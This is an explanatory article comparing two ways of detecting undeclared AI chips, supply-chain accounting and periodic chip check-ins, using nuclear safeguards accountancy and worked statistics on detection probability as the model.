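# Finding undeclared AI chips: counting production against sites, or waiting for chips that stop checking in

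## What is an undeclared AI chip, and what are the two ways to find one?

An AI chip is a specialised processor that data centres use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Analysts add up chips of different makes in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Developing a leading model takes thousands of these chips. They are expensive, few companies can make them, and people can count them one by one, so those who want to control who builds powerful AI often try to control who holds the chips. Anyone who hides chips escapes these rules, so whoever polices them (the verifier) needs a way to find hidden chips.

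A verifier can find undeclared chips in two main ways. It can count every chip that factories make and compare the total with what known sites hold, much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. Or it can leave chips wherever their owners want them, require each one to send a signed message at set intervals, and look for the ones that stop.

### Why limit chips

The rules already in force are US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call these controls indispensable for shaping the course of frontier AI, but say their effect depends on enforcement. Once a chip has been exported, the buyer can resell it, transfer it or build it into a larger cluster.

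Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter kind of rule, not yet in force, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit operations, which require many chips when done in large numbers.

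A verifier could also search for secret data centres directly. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) preferred tracking chips, because hidden buildings may be hard to detect and advances in distributed training let several data centres work as one. The chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

### What counts as undeclared

A chip is undeclared when a rule requires its holder to report it and the verifier has no true record of where it is. It may never have been reported, or it may be recorded at one data centre but physically be in another country. A rule may exempt small holdings, so a chip is not necessarily undeclared just because the verifier doesn't know where it is.

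The definition depends on a record, and good records are often missing. Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors need a list of the chips that should be at a site to confirm that the right ones are there. American export licences and filings give cumulative shipments, not what a site holds today. US rules require inventory logs from one class of pre-approved data centres, but the general record-keeping requirements do not include such logs.

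### Consolidation: chips in declared sites

Under consolidation, chips must sit in declared sites, which are facilities that their owners have reported and inspectors may enter. Under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, each country would have 120 days from the treaty's start to bring its chip clusters above a certain size into declared sites and hand over a register of their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days, and would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving AI chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction, and monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory.

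Consolidation under the draft would involve moving fewer chips than the word suggests. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private ownership. Smaller groups of chips might have to move to a bigger facility, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The advantage for a verifier is that location alone shows whether a chip is undeclared. An inspector who finds a hundred networked H100s in an undeclared warehouse does not have to work out what they were computing.

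Only sets of AI chips above a certain size must be registered, which matters a good deal for counting. The duty applies to a set with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips belong to one set if they share a location, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on the same job over a network. So three eight-chip H100 servers in one building need registering, but two on their own do not. The memory limit covers chips with a lot of memory for their speed. For example, ten chips that are as fast as an H100 but have twice the memory count as only 10 H100-equivalents, but they would need registering because they hold 1,600 gigabytes. Scher and colleagues added this limit to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small sets.

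Smaller sets remain lawful outside declared sites, provided their owners do not pool them into a larger one, rotate them between addresses to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Finding eight H100s in a university basement would therefore not be evidence of a violation. If factories have made 10,000 more chips than declared sites hold, some of the gap may be lawful small holdings. An owner could also split 160 chips into ten sets of 16 at ten addresses. The draft forbids splitting a cluster to avoid registration, but each set would look lawful on its own. Scher and colleagues do not expect many chips to remain outside declared sites once the larger clusters are registered, so they ask countries only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. If many do remain, it will be hard to tell how much of the gap is lawful.

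They chose 16 partly for practical reasons. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would cross the threshold by accident, and a lower threshold would be even harder to enforce. The rest of their argument is based on training time. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the level at which the draft requires developers to report a training run, and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴.

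By the same figures, a diversion of roughly 390 H100s, worth some $12 million at that price, would be large enough to matter, because the hidden chips could reach the banned level in a month. Fewer chips may be needed over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year, which is one reason their draft restricts research as well as chips.

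### Dispersal: chips that must check in

Under dispersal, chips stay with their owners, so a chip's location is not evidence of a violation. Each chip must check in at set intervals by sending an attestation, which is a message signed with a secret key inside the chip. A chip that stops checking in is a sign of a violation, but a weaker one than an undeclared warehouse, because broken chips stop checking in too.

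Proposals differ in what the check-in is for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ties it to a licence. Each chip has a fixed budget of operations and checks in to have it extended. If the budget runs out, the chip shuts down or slows severely. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses using check-ins to verify location, with trusted servers timing a chip's replies to work out the farthest away it could be. If many chips stopped checking in at once, the authorities would know that someone was trying to evade them.

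Researchers disagree about how soon any of this could work. Scher and colleagues chose consolidation because they think today's chips aren't secure enough for remote monitoring, and because owners could decline to update their chips' firmware. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand secret cheating by competent states. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* likewise treats the mechanisms as absent from current hardware, and impossible to add later unless certain firmware is already in place. But Avellar and Grunewald list timing-based location checks among the methods that the US could introduce in about a year, using attestation functions that chips already have. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that H100s contain secure areas that could support such checks.

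Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about who is cheating. Avellar and Grunewald want to catch smugglers, so a method is useful to them if it makes evasion more expensive. Scher and colleagues need a method that can reassure two rival powers that neither is running a secret project, so one that a well-funded intelligence service can break is of little use to them.

American lawmakers have left the choice open. The Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling, would require some mechanism for tracking exported chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee text on "periodic on-site audits or inventories"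 and notes that the Commerce Department would decide which option applies. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could track its chips.

On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved attaching the Act and two other chip export-control bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress had not yet passed the Act.

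A government could also combine the methods. Avellar and Grunewald suggest running timing checks continuously and sending inspectors to follow up on anomalies. Both methods require the verifier to control the supply chain, as Scher and Thiergart stress. Counting fails if smugglers can take chips on their way to a site, and check-ins fail if chips leave the factory without the right hardware. Check-ins also miss any chip that never entered the registry, the list of chip identities, owners and declared places, because the verifier doesn't expect that chip to check in.

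### Where a chip can go missing

Diversion means moving a chip out of the place or use that its owner declared. It can happen at three points:

- Before registration. A chip leaves a factory or packaging plant without a record, or its owner already had it when accounting began and kept quiet. Check-ins cannot reveal such a chip. A count can, if the production figures are honest and go back far enough.
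- In transit. Chips often pass through server builders, distributors and resellers on the way to a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few large distributors and a much more diffuse network of small resellers. They add that timing checks offer little during shipping and warehousing, before anyone has put the chips to work.
- After installation. Someone takes a chip out of a declared site, perhaps leaving something in its place.

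Records do not always show at which of these points a chip disappeared. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald recount the alleged scheme, non-working replica servers with the maker's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. A replica like that can pass a count of stickers, but it cannot sign a message. The genuine chip might still sign from its new location, so a check-in without a location test does not prove that the chip is where it is supposed to be.

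### Delay, probability and false alarms

We can compare the methods on three measures, all of which a lending library can illustrate. Suppose the staff count the books every June and someone steals one in September. The detection delay is the time from the theft to the alarm it causes, which here is nine months.

Suppose the staff check a quarter of the shelves, picked at random. They have a one in four chance of noticing a single missing book. If a thief has taken ten books from widely scattered shelves, the chance that they notice at least one gap rises to about 94 per cent (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The chance of noticing a theft is called the detection probability, and it means little unless the size of the theft is also given. A false alarm happens when the staff report a theft but nobody has stolen anything, for instance because a reader put a book back on the wrong shelf.

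Suppose the library also makes borrowers renew every two weeks. A borrower who steals a book shows up as overdue within two weeks, but so does one who is in hospital. If the staff wait another week before calling, they make fewer mistaken calls but catch the real thief a week later. A book that someone took without borrowing it never becomes overdue.

### Completeness and correctness

A verifier has completeness when it knows about all the chips the rule covers, and correctness when the known chips are doing what their owners declared. Only completeness is at issue here, and counting and check-ins are both attempts to achieve it. Tools for checking correctness, such as inspecting training code or rerunning a declared job, cannot make up for missing chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that its own checks on declared chips cannot stop work in small secret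 data centres, because they apply only to hardware the verifier already monitors.

Correctness has nevertheless received more attention. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international agreements into three tasks: keeping monitored sites from breaking the rules, tracking new chips into monitored sites, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. It found that the proposals concentrate on the first task and give less attention to the other two, which together make up completeness.

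Scher and colleagues argue that hidden chips will still matter after factories have turned out far more new ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips and not only on their share of the total. By the arithmetic above, 390 hidden H100s could perform the same banned training run in a month whether the world held one million AI chips or fifty million. A verifier who tracks every new chip from the factory onward still has to account for the ones that people owned before tracking began.

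## How does nuclear accountancy find missing material, and how well has it worked?

Nuclear inspectors have compared accounts with stocks for more than fifty years, and their record is the best guide we have to how well counting works. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Each country declares its uranium and plutonium, plant operators keep accounts of it, and inspectors check the accounts against what they find. The inspectors have to allow for the possibility that the government itself is diverting material with the help of the plant's bookkeepers.

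### The material balance

An operator divides a plant into areas and closes the accounts for each one at intervals, typically once a year. The gap between the stock that the books show and the stock that staff actually measure is the material unaccounted for, or MUF. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary, whose current edition dates from 2022, defines it with one equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed and PE is the stock at the end. Suppose a store starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg, so its books show 90 kg. If staff measure 88 kg, the MUF is 2 kg. If they measure 91 kg, the MUF is −1 kg, an apparent gain.

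Neither result necessarily means that anything is wrong. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a textbook on IAEA inspections, lists the innocent causes. Scales and chemical analyses have errors. Spent reactor fuel is so radioactive that nobody can measure its plutonium well without dissolving it. Thin layers of material, known as hold-up, also stick to the insides of pipes, tanks and glove boxes and can add up to a significant amount.

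A thief can exploit this by taking some plutonium without falsifying the accounts and hoping that the loss passes for measurement error. Another method is to record a partly emptied container as full. The MUF then stays at zero, and inspectors can find the theft only by measuring the container themselves. A thief can also write off stolen plutonium as waste that nobody checked.

### When a gap becomes an alarm

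To decide whether a MUF is suspicious, inspectors work out how large a gap measurement errors alone would produce. They combine the errors in all four terms into one standard error, σ. If nothing is missing, the MUF should follow a bell curve centred on zero, with about 95 per cent of results within 2σ. The inspectors raise an alarm when the MUF is further from zero than a limit they chose in advance. A tighter limit catches smaller thefts but causes more false alarms. The IAEA gives 1 per cent as an example of an acceptable false-alarm probability. For a test that looks only for losses, that puts the limit at 2.33σ.

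A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel to extract its plutonium. A large one might handle 800 tonnes of fuel a year. If the fuel is 1 per cent plutonium, 8,000 kg of plutonium passes through the plant each year. The IAEA's standard for this type of plant is an error of 1 per cent, so σ is 80 kg and the alarm limit is 186 kg.

The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Yet a theft of 8 kg from this plant would raise the chance of an alarm only from 1 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. A theft of 186 kg would have an even chance of setting off the alarm, and a theft of about 289 kg, enough for 36 bombs, would have a 90 per cent chance. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a theft of 8 kg, the plant would have to cut its error to about 2.2 kg, or less than 0.03 per cent of the plutonium it handles.

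Critics of the IAEA have made the same point. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, estimated that a state could take a bomb's worth of material from its own large reprocessing plant in about a month without being caught, or from a pilot plant a tenth of the size in about a year.

### The Agency's goals

The 8 kg figure is what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The glossary also estimates conversion times, which are how long a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb components if everything else were ready. Earlier editions also included fixed deadlines for detection, which Cochran quotes.

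| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Earlier detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in oxides and other unirradiated compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

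The current glossary ties the time available for detection to the route by which a particular state might get a bomb, and the IAEA plans its inspections for each country accordingly. The agency also has no single target for detection probability. Inspectors commonly choose 20, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on how much assurance they want. They keep the false-alarm probability low because they have to investigate every alarm.

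These goals began as provisional guidelines that an advisory group proposed in 1977, and Cochran disputes several of them. He and his colleagues argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high. He also found it puzzling that the IAEA allowed a month to detect the loss of metal that a state could turn into bomb parts in ten days. He thought even a month left too little time for diplomacy to stop the state from building a bomb.

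The IAEA also did not always meet its goals. According to figures for 2000 published by FDD (2017), an American think tank, inspectors fully met the quantity goal in 88 per cent of cases at 276 facilities with plutonium, highly enriched uranium or similar material, and the timeliness goals at 85 per cent of the facilities.

### Balancing more often

One remedy is to balance the accounts more often. In a month, the plant in the example handles about 667 kg of plutonium. If the error stays at 1 per cent, σ falls to 6.7 kg and the alarm limit to 15.5 kg. A theft of 24 kg within one month would then have a 90 per cent chance of being detected at the end of that month. The chance of detecting a theft of 8 kg rises to 13 per cent, ten times the chance with a yearly balance but still low.

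Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If each monthly test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 11 per cent. To bring that back to 1 per cent, the inspectors would need to raise the monthly limit to about 21 kg, and the chance of catching the 8 kg theft would drop below 3 per cent. Real plants also have trouble getting the monthly error so low, because they cannot empty every tank each month and have to estimate some of the plutonium inside the equipment. The IAEA calls such frequent balancing near real time accountancy.

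A thief who takes small amounts can stay below any monthly limit, so inspectors also use sequential tests, which examine the balances together. The simplest test adds up the MUFs. Suppose a thief takes 8 kg a month for nine months, 72 kg in all. If each month's error is independent of the others, the errors partly cancel, and σ for the nine-month total is 20 kg. The alarm limit is then 46.5 kg, and the chance of detection is 90 per cent. Nine separate monthly tests would detect the theft about 71 per cent of the time, with more false alarms.

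Adding up the monthly figures for missing material also cancels some errors. March's closing stock is April's opening stock, so if staff overestimate it, the March figure will be too low and the April figure too high by the same amount.

Page's test is a more refined version. Each month the inspectors add the new MUF to a running score S and subtract a small allowance k:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + MUF − k)

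They raise an alarm when the score, S, passes a set limit. S can never fall below zero, so a run of apparent gains in the spring cannot hide a theft in the autumn.

None of this helps much against errors that repeat. If a badly calibrated instrument is wrong by the same proportion every month, the errors add up as fast as the thefts do. In the nine-month example, σ would be 60 kg instead of 20 kg, and the chance of detection would fall from 90 to 13 per cent. Even with independent errors, the test would have little chance of finding a theft of only 8 kg spread over a year.

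### Counting instead of measuring

The difficulty so far comes from bulk material (liquids, gases and powders), which operators have to measure. A fuel assembly, by contrast, is an item, meaning a sealed, identifiable object that an inspector can count. In an area that holds only items, the IAEA expects a MUF of exactly zero. Any other result means, without any need for a statistical test, that something is wrong, though it may only be a clerical mistake.

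A count is still easy to fool with dummies. Rosenthal and colleagues imagine a store of forty cans, each with about 2 kg of plutonium. The state empties four cans and puts them back, so the count is still forty. The inspectors don't have to open all of them to find out. The IAEA uses this formula to decide how many to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, D is the number of fakes a thief would need, and β is the accepted chance of missing them all. With forty cans, four fakes and a 10 per cent chance of missing them all, n is 17.5, which inspectors round up to 18.

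Inspectors also need a test that can detect a fake. If a can is empty, they can tell that it is too light by tipping it. If the state has filled it with 2 kg of something else, they need a neutron detector. If the state has instead taken 0.1 kg from each of the other 36 cans, every can still emits neutrons, and only precise measurement or a laboratory sample can reveal the loss.

Inspectors also have to watch for borrowing, in which one plant lends material to another for the day of the inspection so that inspectors count it twice. They can counter this by visiting both plants at the same time or arriving at short notice.

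### Is a chip bulk material or an item?

A finished AI chip is an item, but it starts and ends its life as something closer to bulk material:

- On the wafer. Factories make many chips at once on a disc of silicon, and some of them don't work. Unless the maker records an identity for each one, they resemble fuel pellets, which the IAEA treats as bulk material when they have no individual identities. A verifier who knows how many wafers went in still has to estimate how many good chips came out. If that estimate is off by one percentage point on a million chips, 10,000 chips could vanish inside the error.
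- Packaged, shipped and installed. Once a chip has its own serial number, it is an item, and its balance should come out at zero. Inside a server it resembles a pellet in a sealed fuel rod: counting servers will not show that someone has removed two of the eight chips.
- Scrapped. A bin of shredded chips is bulk material again. Inspectors can weigh it, but they can't easily tell how many chips went in. An owner could report chips as destroyed and sell them, much as a plutonium thief might report false waste. A verifier therefore has to witness the destruction or check the chips just before it.

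For most of its life, then, a chip is easier to account for than plutonium, because nobody can shave 5 per cent off a chip and leave the rest in place. Sampling works well too. The previous section described a diversion of 390 H100s, which could reach the treaty draft's banned training level in a month. If a declared site should hold 10,000 chips and the owner has replaced 390 with dummies, checking 59 chips at random gives a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one dummy, by the IAEA's formula. If the owner has spread the 390 dummies over sites with a million chips in total, inspectors would have to check about 5,900 for the same chance.

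These figures assume that the test can tell a dummy from a working chip. The replica servers in the Super Micro case show that reading labels is not enough to do this. The figures also assume that the inspectors have a complete list of the chips, which a verifier would have to build as part of the chip balance.

### Tokai and THORP

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that a reprocessing plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977. The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported that the government denied anyone could have illicitly removed the missing plutonium. The plant had extracted about 6,900 kg in total, so the gap was about 3 per cent of the expected amount, or some 25 significant quantities. By April the government had revised the gap down to 59 kg, and officials blamed a computational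 error for the discrepancy, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

The IAEA said it was still confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* traces part of the problem to plutonium that had gone into tanks of highly radioactive liquid waste without good measurements. The IAEA had been inspecting the plant since 1977 but did not agree with Japan on random sampling of that waste until 1996.

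There is no evidence of theft at Tokai, but accountancy could not have ruled it out quickly. The revised gap of 59 kg is less than 1 per cent of the plant's output, which is good by the IAEA's standard, but it is enough material for seven bombs.

In a separate case at Tokai, critics called in 1994 for the shutdown of a fuel plant where 70 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for, as The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* (1994) reported. Officials then confirmed that the plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes on the production line (Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) quotes a spokesman who had never expected so much to get stuck). An alarm at a plant like this can correctly show that material is missing from the accounts even when nobody has stolen it.

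Plutonium really did go missing at Britain's Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), through a leak rather than theft. A pipe leading to a measuring tank cracked, and fuel dissolved in acid ran onto the floor of a sealed chamber. The leak began before 28 August 2004, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*. Investigators believe the pipe broke badly around 15 January 2005. The company learned of the leak on 20 April. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* reports that 83,000 litres had escaped by then, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium.

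Accountancy helped to find the leak. Managers sent a camera into the chamber because the material balance did not add up and there were signs of liquid in a drain, according to the US Department of Energy. But they found the leak at least eight months after it started and about three months after the major break. Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)* notes that the plant's safety case had assumed staff would find a leak within days. The company's inquiry, quoted in The Independent (2005), found that staff had missed opportunities to notice the loss between January and April.

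THORP lost 160 kg, or twenty significant quantities, without anyone trying to hide the loss. In the worked example above, a loss of that size would be exactly 2σ, which is below the yearly alarm limit. A thief would also have avoided leaving liquid in the drain, where it could be detected.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Tokai and THORP were failures to measure material that inspectors knew about. Iraq, by contrast, ran a secret weapons programme before 1991 while IAEA inspectors were checking its declared material. Because the programme used undeclared sites, a perfect balance at every declared site would not have revealed it, and it came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections.

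The IAEA had checked the correctness of states' declarations but neglected their completeness. In 1995, its governing board decided that inspections should provide assurance about both. The IAEA found that it already had the legal power to do some of what this required. For example, it could wipe surfaces with clean cloths wherever it had access, look for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium, and use information from other governments. It also had the right to demand special inspections, but these remained rare.

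Other measures needed new legal powers, and about eighty countries took part in negotiating them. The result was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which each country signs separately with the IAEA. Rosenthal and colleagues identify two main changes:

- Countries have to report on their whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines and activities that involve no nuclear material. Exports of certain equipment also go into the reports.
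- Inspectors can visit many more places, including sites with no declared nuclear material.

The Protocol added a way to look for things that no account contains, but the IAEA (2014) said accountancy would "remain at the core" of its work. The IAEA can eventually conclude that all nuclear material in a country with the Protocol has stayed in peaceful use, whereas for a country without it, the IAEA says this only about declared material.

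Reaching the stronger conclusion takes time. According to Hiroshima for Peace, by the early 2020s, a quarter of a century after the Protocol, the IAEA had reached it for 72 countries. It was still evaluating another 60, and 45 more had inspections but no Protocol in force.

### What Baker concludes for AI treaties

Baker reviewed three groups of nuclear agreements: those against the spread of weapons, those limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and those banning tests. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. Weaker, earlier systems did fail, most notably the IAEA's inspections before the reforms, which repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. But each of those secret programmes was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

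Baker cautiously concludes from this that verifying rules on AI training would be no harder than what states have managed before, provided that they prepare. States have already accepted inspectors near sensitive equipment, and the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. By Baker's rough estimate, inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. To prepare, states need to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. They also need to set up a limited verification system early, with powers they can expand quickly, since every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one.

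The advice to start early is well supported, because it took the shock of Iraq to extend the IAEA's powers. The clean record of the strongest systems is weaker evidence that they work. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious cheating under them. If there were three and the systems caught them all, the detection probability could still be as low as 37 per cent, since a system with that probability would catch all three about one time in twenty. The record would also omit any undiscovered violations.

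Baker's proposal combines the two methods rather than relying on counting alone. It depends on mechanisms built into the chips, with inspections to confirm that they are present and intact.

### Where chips differ from plutonium

Declared chips should be easier to account for than plutonium, for the reasons above, but undeclared chips will probably be harder to find than undeclared plutonium. Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. A cloth wiped across a table can show that someone once handled plutonium there. Chips leave no such trace, so a search for hidden chips has to rely on other signs.

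Timing is also less favourable for chip accounting. A thief still needs weeks to make bomb parts from plutonium oxide, or months from spent fuel, but a stolen chip works as soon as it has power and a network. The nearest equivalent to a conversion time is the length of the forbidden training run, which is a month for 390 H100s and three days for 3,900. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty asks countries to update their chip registers every 90 days. Someone who diverted 390 chips just after an update could complete about three such runs before the next one. Finding the chips afterwards would prevent further runs, but the models already trained would still exist.

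Chips also have no stable significant quantity. The IAEA has used 8 kg of plutonium for decades, and although Cochran thinks the figure is too high, the physics behind it does not change from year to year. The number of chips that matters falls as algorithms improve. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that 390 chips can train in a month today would need 130 next year and about 43 the year after. A verifier would have to detect smaller and smaller diversions, and inspectors would need to sample roughly three times as many chips each year.

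Finally, a plutonium thief has to move the plutonium, but the owner of a declared chip can misuse it in place, and a chip balance cannot detect that misuse.

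## How would a chip balance be drawn up from factory to data centre?

A chip balance compares the number of chips that a country, a company or the whole world should have with the number that inspectors find. The difference is the number of unaccounted-for chips, U:

U = (B + P + R) − (S + D) − E

B is the opening stock, P is production, R is receipts, S is shipments, D is certified destruction and E is the stock that inspectors find at the end. U is the difference between the stock shown in the books and E. Suppose a country without chip factories starts a quarter with 100,000 AI chips, imports 20,000, exports 5,000 and destroys 500 in front of inspectors. Its books show 114,500 chips. If inspectors find 113,900, U is 600.

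In a balance for the whole world, one country's shipments are another's receipts, so they cancel. Once the verifier knows the opening stock, production is the figure to get right. If a factory makes 5,000 chips without recording them and hides them, they are missing from both P and E, and U stays at zero. Inspectors at data centres would not notice that these chips were absent, because they never expected to find them. The verifier therefore needs ways to check production that don't rely on the factory's own declarations.

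### The steps from wafer to scrap

A chip factory, or fab, prints many copies of a design, called dies, on each wafer. Machines test the dies, and the ones that work go on to packaging.

Leading AI chips use CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), a packaging method of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. According to the research group Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, the packaging plant sets the die and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the die and the memory. Other firms then mount the finished chips on boards and build the boards into servers.

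| Step | What to count | Who holds the record | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer | Wafers started, finished and scrapped | Fab | Purchases of blank wafers; counters on the machines |
| Die and test | Working dies and rejects | Fab or testing firm | Wafers times dies per wafer; retests of rejects |
| Packaging | Dies and memory stacks used; good and failed packages | Packaging plant | Memory makers' deliveries; packaging capacity |
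| Board | Chips mounted; failed boards | Board assembler | Chip numbers from the packaging plant |
| Server | Which chips went into which server | Server builder | Deliveries of boards; numbers read from the running chips |
| Shipment | Chips sent and received | Exporter, carrier, reseller, buyer | Customs filings; carrier tracking |
| Installation | Chips in each rack | Data centre operator | Random inspections; electricity use |
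| Repair | Chips removed and replaced | Operator and chip maker | Failed chips, matched by number |
| Destruction | Chips destroyed, by number | Recycler | Inspectors who test the chips first and then watch |

Two records are a check on each other only if their keepers would have to collude to make false figures match. A memory maker in South Korea and a packaging plant in Taiwan might have no reason to collude. But a government that controls both the fab and the packaging plant could order them to leave the same 5,000 chips out of their records, and the verifier would then need its own instruments or inspectors.

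### Why the error is largest before dies have identities

A fab's yield is the share of dies that work. It differs between designs and tends to improve as engineers gain experience with them. A verifier who knows only how many wafers entered the fab has to estimate the yield.

Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies each, or 600,000 dies in total. The verifier expects 70 per cent of them, or 420,000, to work. Its yield estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the standard error of the expected output, σ, is 1 per cent of 600,000, or 6,000 dies. The verifier can use the same alarm test as nuclear inspectors. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it raises an alarm if output is more than 1.645σ, or about 9,870 dies, below the expected figure.

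Now someone steals 5,000 working dies. If the true yield was exactly 70 per cent, the fab declares 415,000, which looks like a yield of 69.2 per cent. Allowing for the uncertainty in the yield, the chance of an alarm is

P(Z > 1.645 − 5,000/6,000) = P(Z > 0.81) ≈ 21 per cent

where Z follows the standard bell curve. To have a 90 per cent chance of setting off the alarm, a thief would have to take about 17,600 dies. A theft of 390, enough for a banned training run in a month, would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to 5.7 per cent.

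Larger batches don't solve this, because the verifier is uncertain what the average yield should be, and the same mistake can repeat in every batch. Random differences between wafers average out. If the yield varies by five points from one wafer to the next, the average over 10,000 wafers varies by only 0.05 points. But a repeated mistake would grow to 72,000 dies over twelve such batches.

Inspectors could test some wafers themselves. With the same five-point variation, testing 100 randomly chosen wafers would estimate the average yield to within half a point. The chance of detecting the theft of 5,000 would rise to about 51 per cent.

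It is much better to count every die and every reject. The balance at the test step then needs no estimate of the yield:

missing dies = dies on the wafers − working dies passed on − rejects − dies still waiting

If the fab starts with 600,000 dies, passes on 415,000, has 180,000 rejects in storage and none waiting, then 5,000 are missing. Even a single missing die would show up. The fab has to keep its rejects until inspectors have counted them.

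A thief could respond by labelling 5,000 working dies as rejects. The fab would declare 415,000 working dies and 185,000 rejects, the books would balance, and the 5,000 could leave later as scrap. To catch this, inspectors would retest some of the rejects before anyone removed them. Retesting about 111 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 5,000. Testing machines also sometimes reject working dies by mistake, so a single working die among the rejects would justify more tests but wouldn't prove theft.

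Giving each die an identity is better still. A fab can record each die's wafer and its position on that wafer, and can burn a number into the die. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that chips often have a burned-in serial number that inspectors can read from the outside and electronically. If the balance then has a gap, the verifier knows which chips are missing. A surplus at one site can no longer cancel a loss at another, and the verifier can spot two sites that claim the same chip.

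### Memory and packaging as cross-checks

A stolen die is of little use without memory and packaging, and few companies can supply either. Koopmanschap and Barten list the main suppliers:

- TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips (processors). It also dominates the advanced packaging of AI chips, where no other firm matches its scale or yield.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory.
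- The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

According to the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips.

Memory and packaging are also easier to compare with AI chip production than wafers are. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12 per cent of the advanced logic dies. Undeclared AI dies could therefore be concealed among a much larger number of phone processors and other chips, while there are far fewer lawful products among which to conceal undeclared memory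 stacks.

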